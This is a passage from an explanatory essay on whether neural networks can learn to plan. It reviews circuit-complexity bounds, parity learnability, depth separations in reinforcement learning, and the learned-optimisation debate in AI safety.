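This procedure becomes a planner if it stores the length D of the shortest route found so far instead of true or false, with Dᵣ₊₁(i, j) set to the smallest value of Dᵣ(i, k) + Dᵣ(k, j) over all k. After the last round, the agent compares the corners it could move to and picks the one closest to the goal. This is planning by the definition in the background section, because it computes the consequences of several routes and compares them. Threshold circuits can add two numbers and find the smallest of n numbers in constant depth. For any fixed horizon, such as 1,000 streets, the number of rounds is also fixed, so the problem lies inside TC0 for towns of every size. The conjectures about circuits therefore do not rule out planning up to a fixed horizon.

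Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can do path doubling. Their construction uses 17 layers to set up the problem, two for each round and one to read off the answer. For n corners, the total is 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, with the logarithm rounded up, which gives 38 layers for 1,024 corners. A transformer with 32 layers, as some small language models have, can handle up to 128 corners this way, and one with 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion.

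The last figure needs caution because the construction also requires n³ blank tokens as working space for n corners, which is about two million tokens for 128 corners and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. A context window of 256,000 tokens would have room for only 63 corners, so in this construction context length limits the network long before depth does.

Other constructions need fewer resources. The one in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses no padding tokens, and its depth is proportional to the logarithm of D, the largest distance between connected points. Each token's list of numbers grows only as a small power of the input length. However, the paper's model lets the network apply any function to a single token without counting the computation involved, so it understates the computation required. The paper also shows that logarithmic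 growth in depth is probably unavoidable, assuming another conjecture, that parallel computers with limited memory per machine need about log n rounds to tell one large ring from two half-sized ones.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, derive an exact distance limit for a simplified transformer. Each attention layer multiplies together three copies of what the network has found so far, which triples the distance covered. With L layers, the network can be correct on every graph with distances up to 3ᴸ, so seven layers reach 2,187 steps. If the weights are not negative, it must fail on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. The architecture does set a limit here, but the limit rises exponentially with depth. Guo puts the limit for twelve transformer architectures at between 19 and 31. Four layers of the simplified transformer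 can handle 81 steps, so Guo's figures cannot be a general limit on multi-step problems. At most, they hold for tasks that lack this kind of shortcut.

### Shortcuts for predicting what happens

Shortcuts also exist for predicting the result of a long series of actions. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied finite automata, which have a limited number of states and move between them according to each input symbol. One example is a robot on a row of cells that moves left or right on command and stays put when it hits a wall. Finding its position after 1,000 commands seems to require processing them in order.

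But each command is a function from cells to cells, so a network can combine commands without knowing where the robot starts. It can merge them in neighbouring pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, and after ten rounds it has one function for the entire series. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton in this way, with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. For many automata, constant depth is enough. The robot between two walls needs only two layers, regardless of the length of the row or the number of commands. The exceptions are automata whose moves combine in ways about as complex as the permutations of five objects. A constant-depth transformer can simulate these only if the complexity class TC0 equals NC1, the class that contains it, which most theorists doubt.

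This kind of shortcut predicts the outcome of one given plan. A planner also has to compare plans, and path doubling does that efficiently only when it can list all the states. It can list the street corners of a town, but not the positions in chess. With 30 moves available at each turn, looking ahead four turns means examining 810,000 lines of play, which a large network could conceivably do in parallel. Looking ahead ten turns means examining about 6 × 10¹⁴, which it could not. Parallel computation does not always help, either. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) note that even transformers whose depth grows with log n cannot evaluate every circuit given to them as input, unless another standard conjecture is false. A planner may likewise have to work step by step in a world where each event depends on the last in an equally irregular way.

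### How much the bounds rule out

If the conjectures hold, no single network of fixed depth can solve every instance of reachability exactly in one forward pass. Widening the network does not help unless the width grows faster than any fixed power of the input length.

This limit is real, but it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Every network fails on graphs above some size, but a large enough network exists for any given graph size. Popular accounts tend to report only the first point. Peng gave both to Quanta Magazine, saying that larger models can solve much harder problems but also fail when the problems are scaled up. The proofs do not establish the size at which a given network starts to fail, and in an earlier case that size was too large to matter. Peng and colleagues recall that Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot recognise parity or balanced parentheses, after which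 others found transformers that do so reliably for all practical purposes.

The limit also rules out only networks that solve every instance correctly, so a network that solved 99.9% of the mazes it met would not contradict it. For some problems, though, theorists have shown that approximate solutions are hard as well. Finally, the limit applies to a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal state in their 2022 paper that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their formal setup. Language models read their own output in this way when they write out their reasoning.

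### The argument from loops

Millidge makes the informal argument, which does not mention circuits, in a postscript to the Conjecture post on direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisers, Millidge observes, typically need a lot of iteration and search, whereas current networks have a forward pass of fixed length, no recurrence, and no support for the branching that tree search requires. Millidge therefore expects powerful optimisers to be "quite challenging" to implement inside such a network, but is fairly uncertain and adds that larger networks or new architectures might change this.

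An unfinished forum post, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, develops the argument at greater length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, compares training to evolution, which produced humans with goals of their own. The post argues that a single mutation can create a loop because genes build physical structures, such as neurons, that act repeatedly over a lifetime. In a standard network or a transformer, each weight is used only once per forward pass. To evaluate ten options in turn, the network would need ten copies of the evaluation in its weights, and gradient descent has no way to coordinate them. The post also disputes a common reason for expecting learned optimisers, that they are simple and training favours simple algorithms, because a network has to spell out every repetition of a loop that would be short in a programming language.

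The writer stopped work on the post after finding a paper that seemed to show that transformers trained on linear regression carry out gradient descent internally. The writer published the unfinished draft, admitting that its thesis had failed, but later reinstated the thesis, arguing that the result concerned a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems and did not show that looping algorithms are easy to learn in general.

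As a commenter on the post pointed out, attention is close to a step of gradient descent, which makes the regression result less surprising. If the prompt contains examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and asks for the y that belongs to a new x, a linear predictor can start with all its weights at zero and take one gradient step on the squared error. Its prediction for x is then η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x) over the examples, where η is the step size. An attention layer without the usual rescaling computes the same thing, because it compares x with each xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ in proportion to the match. The architecture therefore already provides something close to an optimisation step in each layer. This covers one simple kind of optimiser, and it hardly shows that attention is equally close to a search over plans.

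Repetition itself is not a serious obstacle, because a network can hold ten copies of a computation in ten groups of layers. This takes ten times as many weights as one copy, and path doubling needs no more than ten copies to cover 1,000 steps. The post's point about coordination is stronger, although the post is wrong that gradient descent changes one weight at a time. Gradient descent changes all the weights together, but calculates each change as if the other weights stayed fixed. Training would therefore be unlikely to find a loop that was useless until its last copy was in place, but partial loops can be useful. A layer that finds routes of two streets gets nearby destinations right, and another layer that extends these routes to four streets gets more destinations right. Another commenter made this point more generally, arguing that if computing one optimisation step lowers the loss,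 training will reinforce that computation even if no other layer does anything similar.

Both versions of the argument also assume that search means examining candidates one after another, as a textbook tree search does. Path doubling compares an enormous number of routes without branching or returning to any of them. Nobody has shown what architecture search requires, so the absence of loops does not prove that a forward pass does not search. The argument can support the weaker claim that gradient descent will rarely find weights that make a forward pass search. Even that claim does not extend to recurrent networks, which use their weights repeatedly. The post sets these networks aside, remarking that they are more worrying.

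## The view that training decides, whatever the network could represent

The claim that networks can represent any planner and the claim that a single forward pass cannot plan both concern what a network could compute under some choice of weights. A trained network has only the weights at which training stopped, and its behaviour depends on those weights alone. The third position therefore holds that whether a network plans depends on which function gradient descent reaches from its starting point.

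The clearest evidence that existence and learning can come apart is parity (is the number of ones odd?).

### Easy to compute, hard to learn

Let s be the number of ones among three bits, and let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, the function applied by a very common type of unit called a ReLU. Then r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2) equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so three ReLUs compute the parity of three bits. Each further bit takes one more unit. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a general construction that computes the parity of any subset S of the input bits and uses |S| + 1 units with weights of modest size. Transformers can compute parity too, although *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether one layer is enough.

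A few examples also contain all the information a learner needs. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of three bits, and the strings 110, 011 and 100 are all labelled 1. Let zᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Modulo 2, the examples give z₁ + z₂ = 1, z₂ + z₃ = 1 and z₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. In general, the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly from these examples, but gradient descent fails because it uses them differently.

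### Averages that carry almost no signal

The usual explanation relies on the statistical-query model of learning, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998. An algorithm in this model has access only to averages, not to individual examples. For each query, it specifies a function φ(x, y) and receives the function's average over all inputs x and their labels y, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on a whole data set is roughly an algorithm of this kind, because the gradient is the derivative of the loss averaged over the examples.

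If the bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a subset S is the product of the bits in S. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. For any query with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with it. The oracle that answers the queries can return the same number for all the others, so the learner can't tell them apart. Zhao gives this reasoning as the intuition behind the full proof.

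With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query tests at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) parities. Testing half of them would take about 6 × 10²³ queries. The problem is much easier if the learner knows that the subset is small. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so the learner can try them all. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better than this exhaustive search.

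Greater expressivity does not help here. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* points out that any class of functions containing the parities is at least as hard to learn as the parities.

Shoshani and Shamir identify two weaknesses in the argument. It allows the errors in the answers to be as misleading as possible, whereas the errors in real training are not chosen to mislead. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which might not be one anybody cares about. In practice, gradient descent also fails on one fixed and obvious target, the parity of all the bits.

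Shoshani and Shamir therefore proved a result for every fixed parity of sufficient size, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, random initial weights, and a little random noise in each step of gradient descent. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is active. For a unit with random weights, the expected square of this correlation is less than 6e^(−|S|/4). When S has 100 bits, this is below 10⁻¹⁰, so the correlation is typically smaller than 10⁻⁵. The noise then outweighs the gradient, and the weights drift at random. Some directions have a large gradient, such as the one that gives equal weight to every bit in S, but a random start almost never lies near them.

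The theorem covers a simplified loss, and its constants are loose. With 2,000 input bits, 2,000 hidden units, 1,000 steps, and a standard deviation of 1 for the initial weights and the noise, it applies only to parities of more than about 1,700 bits. In practice, networks fail on parities of far fewer bits. The result also depends on the kind of network. Shoshani and Shamir mention earlier work in which networks with bump-shaped units and whole-number initial weights made some progress on parity. A proof that a fixed function is hard to learn has to assume a particular architecture and starting point, since one could always start with weights that already compute the function.

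### Sensitivity and narrow minima

For transformers there is a different explanation, which looks at the weights that solve the problem. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, start from a measure of how much a function depends on single bits. The sensitivity of f on an input x, written s(x, f), is the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes the value of f. The average sensitivity is its mean over all inputs of length n:

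asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f).

For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, because every flip changes the answer. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority, which is 1 if most of the bits are 1, has sensitivity 0 on 000 and 111 and sensitivity 2 on each of the other six strings, so its average is 12/8 = 1.5. As the number of bits n grows, parity's average sensitivity grows in proportion to n and majority's in proportion to √n, while the first-bit function's stays at 1.

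Hahn and Rofin take a transformer that computes f with outputs of +1 and −1 and shift its weights by a tiny random amount. However small the shift, on long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about asₙ(f)/n, provided the network is much wider than it is deep, as real ones are. For parity this bound is close to 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority the bound shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

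Attention averages over n tokens, so flipping one input bit usually shifts the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network must reverse its answer when that bit flips, so it has to magnify the difference, which it can do through layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the numbers are almost equal, the divisor is close to zero and tiny differences become large. But a small random change to the weights usually makes the numbers less equal, which sharply reduces the magnification. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a narrow minimum of the loss, and a network whose weights end up slightly outside it will fail on long inputs.

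The problem goes away if the network writes down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step then depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares seven theories of what transformers can do, and only Hahn and Rofin's is about learnability. Their theorems hold in the limit of very long inputs and for encoders, in which every token can attend to all the others. Hahn and Rofin also acknowledge that the theorems describe the shape of the loss and not the path training takes through it.

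Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extend the analysis to the start of training. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has some inputs of low sensitivity. When inputs are long enough, functions with no input of sensitivity zero occupy zero volume in weight space. Parity and the first-bit function are both examples, the latter because flipping the first bit always changes the answer.

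Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable", which seems too strong. Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes wx, and the examples follow y = 2x. A random starting weight has zero probability of being exactly 2, yet gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to 2. Zero volume at the start is a reason to expect difficulty, but a proof of unlearnability would also have to account for how training changes the weights. Hahn and Rofin themselves cite experiments in which transformers learned the first-bit function well.

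Planning is also probably unlike parity, which changes whenever a single input bit flips. Suppose a shortest route through a 10 by 10 maze uses 20 of its cells. Blocking any other cell leaves this route open and still shortest, and opening a blocked cell matters only if it creates a shortcut. Most single changes to the maze therefore leave the best first move the same. Parity shows that training can fail to find weights that compute a function even when such weights exist, but it does not show that training fails to find planners.

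### Networks built so that training always succeeds

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved nearly the opposite of the hardness results. For any class of functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, there is a polynomial-size network with specially chosen initial weights that learns the class about as accurately by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The initial weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target. The result applies to parities, among other classes.

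The construction divides the network into a memory and a built-in circuit. The memory has one component for every combination of training step, input bit and possible value of that bit. For 100-bit parity with 200 examples, it has 2 × 100 × 200 = 40,000 components. At each step, the circuit makes the gradient change exactly the components that record the current example. The circuit's own units operate where their activation function is flat, so their gradients are zero and training leaves them essentially unchanged. After the last example, the circuit runs the learning algorithm on everything in the memory. For parity, this algorithm could be Gaussian elimination.

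This does not contradict the statistical-query argument, because the gradient on a single example contains details that averaging over all examples blends together. Abbe and Sandon proved that when training uses full gradients, which are averaged in this way, with a tiny amount of noise, no polynomial-size network can learn random parities of n bits to an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, for large n and any initial weights.

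The positive result has little bearing on ordinary training. The initial weights already contain the learning algorithm, and gradient descent only writes to memory. Nobody uses the network's activation function in practice, and in the version of the proof that tolerates noise, the step size is about 2 × 10⁸³. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" and note that running the algorithm directly would be much more efficient. They also sketch how a more reasonable network might do the same, but that network would still start from weights designed for the purpose.

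The theorem is another existence result, showing that suitable initial weights exist. It refutes the claim that gradient descent can never produce a planner, because if an efficient algorithm can learn to plan from examples, some network trained by gradient descent can too. But it gives no reason to expect a network with random initial weights to learn to plan.

### Why training might favour search

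If gradient descent reaches only some of the functions and algorithms that a network can represent, the question for AI safety is whether search is one of those it reaches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the classic argument that it may be. The paper discusses the conditions under which training would produce a learned optimiser, and two of its arguments have dominated later debate.

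One argument is that varied tasks favour search. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Producing a network that can itself apply x bits of search in each situation uses up f(x) of these. The rest goes into tuning fixed responses and has to be spread over all N situations, so each situation receives

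(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Say, purely for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, and nearly all the effort goes into fixed responses. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 50, which gives each situation 125 bits instead of the 100 it would get without search. With 1,000 kinds, it is best to spend everything on search, which gives 100 bits instead of 10.

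Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model. Its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that tuning for one situation is useless in all the others. In a town, the rule "head towards the destination" helps at almost every corner, so fixed heuristics can cover far more situations than the model allows. The model also assumes that training divides its effort in the best possible way, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

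The other argument is about compression. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training is biased towards compact algorithms, it might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the network were trained on only one maze.

The paper treats expressivity as one condition among several and calls it model capacity, meaning the range of algorithms that training could find in a given architecture. A larger range is more likely to include a learned optimiser, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized" to find one (the base optimizer is the training method). Capacity in this sense concerns algorithms and not only functions. A lookup table can represent any function on a finite set of inputs, but Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that learns each output separately will never be an optimiser. Less capacity can even favour search, because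 a small network has to compress its policy to perform well.

The other conditions mostly concern training. Gradient descent needs a path along which performance improves more or less steadily, but a search algorithm may not help until much of it has been learned. A penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance. The ability to store intermediate results between steps would favour search by giving the network more time to complete it.

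### Search costs computation

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the compression argument. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of compactness, is the length of the shortest program that performs a task, regardless of how long it takes to run. For example, one very short program for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. Human programmers often prefer short programs to fast ones because their own time costs more than the computer's.

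Deep learning instead fixes the amount of computation in advance. In Vendrov's illustration, training optimizes for the best approximate answer a network can give using at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. The network can't use the same computation or memory both to evaluate candidates and to improve a direct policy. Vendrov therefore thinks "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" is at least as likely as search.

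The argument applies only to search, by which Vendrov means evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. This is close to planning as the background section defines it. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a desired one and acts on the difference without searching, and Vendrov accepts that gradient descent may well select for goal-directed behaviour of this kind. Vendrov also makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where there may be no more efficient method than search.

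John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that efficient search rarely tries out complete plans. Someone planning a trip to the shops first finds a free slot in their calendar, then picks a shop near where they will be, and leaves the exact route for later. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan that achieves it.

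Such a process needs heuristics to be fast, and Wentworth argues that there are general ways to produce them. One is to drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem. Without walls, the shortest path through a maze is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line helps decide which corridors to explore first in the real maze. This heuristic depends on the environment but works for many destinations, so a network could learn it once and use it for many goals. A search can also call itself on smaller problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A single procedure that accepts any pair of cities can handle all three searches, and is more compact than a separate procedure for each pair.

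In the comments, Vendrov accepted the point about heuristics and came to think it substantially more likely that networks would develop efficient search algorithms. Vendrov still held that the ability of search to call itself favours search only in recurrent networks, and still rejected the argument from compactness.

That argument rests on a claim about volume. If an algorithm needs few of a network's parameters, the others can take any value, so many settings of the weights implement the algorithm and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov objected that it should then be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that even a factor of two would mean an enormous number of free directions, and that these need not line up with individual parameters that could be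 deleted. Bushnaq is right that the shrinking test is inconclusive. The two also disagreed about whether common training methods' preference for small weights amounts to a preference for short descriptions. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that the two preferences are related, but did not claim to have shown that they are the same.

### Where expressivity enters the dispute

Very little of this disagreement is about what networks can represent. Wentworth assumes an architecture that is "expressive enough" to contain general search. Path doubling already establishes much of this for routes of bounded length. It also weakens Vendrov's point about recurrent networks, since successive layers can hold copies of the same procedure. The remaining premises are about training, so no theorem about representable functions can establish them. They are that varied tasks reward search more than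 heuristics, that a partly developed search procedure already improves performance, that the benefits of search outweigh the computation it requires, and that training favours compact algorithms.

Parity is a problem for the premise about compactness. A program for parity fits on one line, and a few dozen units can compute it for strings of a few dozen bits. By the argument from volume, it should be among the first things a transformer learns. Yet Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the weights needed to compute it for long inputs are rare and fragile. An algorithm can use few weights and still be hard to find if those weights must have very precise values. How precise they must be for a search algorithm is unknown, so its short description is weak evidence that training will find it.

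## Does acting well over a long horizon require a deep network?

Looking further ahead takes more steps of computation, and each layer supplies one, so a network might need more layers to act well over a longer horizon. The circuit bounds on transformers do not settle this, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. Depth separations are more relevant. These are proofs that a small deep network computes some function that a shallower network can match only if it is enormous. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) presents a decision problem that has very simple rules but whose best policy is a function of this kind. This result could suggest that a network of ordinary size must contain a planner if it acts well over a long horizon.

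Their problem is a close relative of the best-known depth separation, which concerns a sawtooth.

### Folding and adding

The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. If r is the ReLU function, then T(x) = r(2r(x) − 4r(x − 1/2)), so a network can compute it with two units in one layer and one in the next. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) studies networks that apply this map repeatedly. Starting from x = 0.3, the successive values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so applying T again produces a complete tent over that interval, and another between 1/2 and 1. Every further application doubles the number of tents. After k applications, the graph has 2ᵏ⁻¹ tents and 2ᵏ straight pieces. For k = 10, this makes 512 tents and 1,024 pieces, from 20 layers of at most two units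 each.

Adding units to a single layer is a much less effective way to create linear pieces than adding layers. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU bends the graph at one point, so 1,024 pieces take at least 1,023 units. More generally, adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, but feeding one into the other can give ab. A network with l layers of m ReLUs therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units per layer.

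Telgarsky turned this into a theorem using 2ᵏ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, labelled alternately 0 and 1. A network with 2k layers of two units labels all of them correctly. Any network with l layers and at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units per layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong, because its graph has too few pieces to cross the threshold between the labels often enough, so it gives the same label to long runs of points. With k = 43, for example, 86 layers of two units correctly label almost nine trillion points, while every two-layer network with up to 524,288 units per layer mislabels at least a sixth of them.

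Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that for every k, there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to an average error below 1/64 over the whole range of inputs. With k = 20, this compares a network of 16,008 layers with networks of at most 20, so it does not show that adding a 21st layer would help.

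Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a gap between what two-layer and three-layer networks can approximate efficiently, counting the output as a layer. Their function takes an input with d dimensions and depends almost entirely on its distance from the origin. In a three-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate the square of each coordinate. The sum of these squares gives the squared distance, and the second hidden layer applies a function of one variable to it. This takes a width proportional to d^(19/4). In a two-layer network, each hidden unit varies in only one direction, and Eldan and Shamir prove that the network's average squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the number of units grows exponentially with d. The slope of their function grows only as a power of d, while the sawtooth has a slope of 2ᵏ, and this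 difference matters for training.

### A decision problem made of binary digits

Neither function involves choosing actions. Dong and colleagues constructed a problem with two actions, in which the state s is a number between 0 and 1 and is easiest to follow in binary. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole part, which shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, again dropping any whole part. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and rewards much more than H steps away have little weight. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit of s is 1, and a small penalty of 2(γᴴ⁻¹ − γᴴ) whenever it takes action 1. For each action, the graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces.

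Suppose H is 4, so that γ is 0.75, and the state is 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110. Action 1 adds 0.0001 and leads to 0.0111, whose fourth digit is now a 1. Three more shifts bring that digit to the front, where it yields a reward of 1. Because the reward comes four steps from now, it is worth 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This is more than the fee of about 0.21, so action 1 is the better choice. If the fifth digit of the original state had already been a 1, the same addition would have turned it into a 0.

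The best policy takes action 1 exactly when binary digit H + 1 of the state s is 0. As s rises from 0 to 1, that digit changes at every multiple of 2^−(H+1), so the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 when H = 10.

Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that earns only 92% of the best expected reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network of fixed depth has too few if its width grows only as a power of H. A policy with too few pieces takes the same action throughout most of the tiny intervals on which the correct action changes halfway, so it is wrong about half the time there. It also can't steer towards states that it handles better, because the shifting of digits keeps spreading the states almost evenly over the whole range.

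The constants in the proof require H to be above 500. At that horizon the agent has to read roughly the 500th binary digit of a single measurement, which requires a precision of one part in 10¹⁵⁰. No sensor is that precise, so little about physical tasks follows from the theorem alone.

Dong and colleagues therefore also looked at random problems with a horizon of 10, for which they could compute the best policy exactly. Among 1,000 problems whose rules had at most four pieces, 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When they generated rules that fluctuated more, 68.7% of the problems had a best policy with more than 1,000 pieces. Simple rules can therefore lead to complicated best policies outside that one construction, although these problems still have a single number as their state.

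### What a few steps of planning save

A planner avoids the difficulty by storing the rules instead of the policy. A k-step planner uses the rules to predict where each sequence of actions leads, adds up the rewards along the way, and adds a stored estimate Q of the value of the final state and action. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. In the digit problem, Dong and colleagues show that such a planner acts perfectly with a Q of only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces. Each planning step halves the number of pieces the network must store, so k steps multiply the complexity of the policy that a given network can produce by 2ᵏ. With H = 10, three steps reduce the requirement from 2,048 pieces to 256, and ten steps reduce it to two.

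The planner needs more computation for each decision, however. If it tries every sequence, planning ten steps ahead multiplies the work by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The saving also depends on the rules being simpler than the policy, which is not always the case. Dong and colleagues point out that part of the state may change in very complicated ways without affecting the reward. A planner that modelled everything would have to learn those changes, but a direct policy could ignore them.

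In their main test, the researchers trained a deep Q-network on one random problem whose best policy has 765 pieces. This method trains a network to estimate the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. With one hidden layer of up to 16,384 units and a million trajectories of experience, it never came close to the best reward. SLBO and MBPO, which learn a model of the rules but still use networks to represent the policy and the values, also failed. The researchers then gave a deep Q-network with only 64 hidden units a planner that used a learned model of the rules. Planning three steps ahead was enough to get a nearly optimal reward.

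This planner, called BOOTS, can be added to any trained value function without changing the training. On simulated robots, planning four steps ahead helped on the four-legged Ant and greatly improved performance on Humanoid, where it beat the best previous result. It helped little on simpler robots. Planning 16 steps ahead on Humanoid did not work well, probably because errors in the learned model accumulated.

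### Reading a digit is not planning

A network that acts well in such a problem need not plan. The best policy in the digit problem depends on only one digit of the state, which a deep network can read by folding. The network applies the tent map H + 1 times to s + 2^−(H+2). The result is at least 1/2 when digit H + 1 is 0 and below 1/2 when it is 1, except at points exactly on a boundary. For H = 10 this takes 22 layers of at most two units, followed by one comparison with 1/2. The network contains no record of the rewards and does not compare the two actions.

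The folding can fairly be described as a kind of foresight. If the agent took action 0 for the next H steps, digit H + 1 would arrive at the front, so the network in effect computes whether doing nothing would lead to a reward at that time. But this prediction covers only one course of action, and planning requires comparing several.

The need for depth also comes from how the agent receives the state. If it received the binary digits as separate inputs, the best policy for every horizon H would be a single unit that outputs 1 minus input number H + 1. The decision problem would be the same, with equally distant consequences, but the policy would need no hidden layer. In other problems, the horizon makes no difference to the depth needed. A robot 1,000 cells from a charger at the end of a corridor does best by always moving towards it, and that policy has one piece.

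The theorem of Dong and colleagues therefore implies that acting well in the digit problem requires an exponentially wide network, a deep network, or planning. Good behaviour implies extra computation outside the network, such as the planning in BOOTS, only if the network is known to be shallow and of modest size.

### Was it capacity or learning that failed?

Dong and colleagues attribute the deep Q-network's failure to a lack of expressivity. Their largest network, with a hidden layer of 16,384 ReLUs, can produce at most 16,385 linear pieces. The exact value function in their test problem has about 40,000, so no setting of the weights reproduces it. But to act perfectly, the network only has to assign the better action the higher value in each state, which takes about 765 pieces. Weights that give the best policy therefore existed, but training did not find them. Part of the reason may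 be that the method trains the network to match values rather than to choose actions.

Two of their other findings also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. They tried a network with one layer for each step of the horizon, which could represent the value function by repeating the Bellman update, and found it hard to train even on this toy problem. They also searched for realistic environments, including robotic manipulation tasks, in which a large network could not represent the value function, and found none. In those environments a direct policy eventually reached the best known performance. BOOTS did not improve on that performance, but it helped the agent reach it with less experience. If training stops early, poor performance caused by too little data can easily be mistaken for a lack of network capacity.

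### Why gradient descent cannot find the sawtooth

A deeper network can represent the digit policy, but Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent would not find it at long horizons. They show that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if some three-layer network approximates it at least slightly better than a network that always outputs 0. They apply this to the sign of Telgarsky's sawtooth, a function that is +1 where digit n of the input is 0 and −1 where that digit is 1. With n = H + 1, this function is the best policy in the digit problem.

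As with parity, the gradient depends on a very weak correlation, here between the target and a function g(x) that measures how much the output changes when a given weight changes slightly. With ordinary random weights, g varies gently with x. Suppose its slope is at most L. The target alternates between +1 and −1 on intervals of width w = 2^−(H+1), and g changes by at most Lw from one interval to the next, so the contributions of neighbouring intervals almost cancel, leaving a total correlation of at most Lw/2. For L = 1 and H = 10 this is 1/4,096, weak but perhaps usable. For H = 50 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of standard 64-bit arithmetic. The weights then hardly move, so the gradient at the next step is no stronger. The proof uses shallow networks because they can approximate any gently varying function. If g had a noticeable correlation with the target, a shallow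 network that imitated g would have one too.

This applies even if a teacher tells the network the correct action for every state, so the obstacle is not a shortage of rewards or exploration. Malach and colleagues also consider scaling the gradient up to a fixed size, but reject this because a finite-precision computer would round the gradient to zero before it could be scaled.

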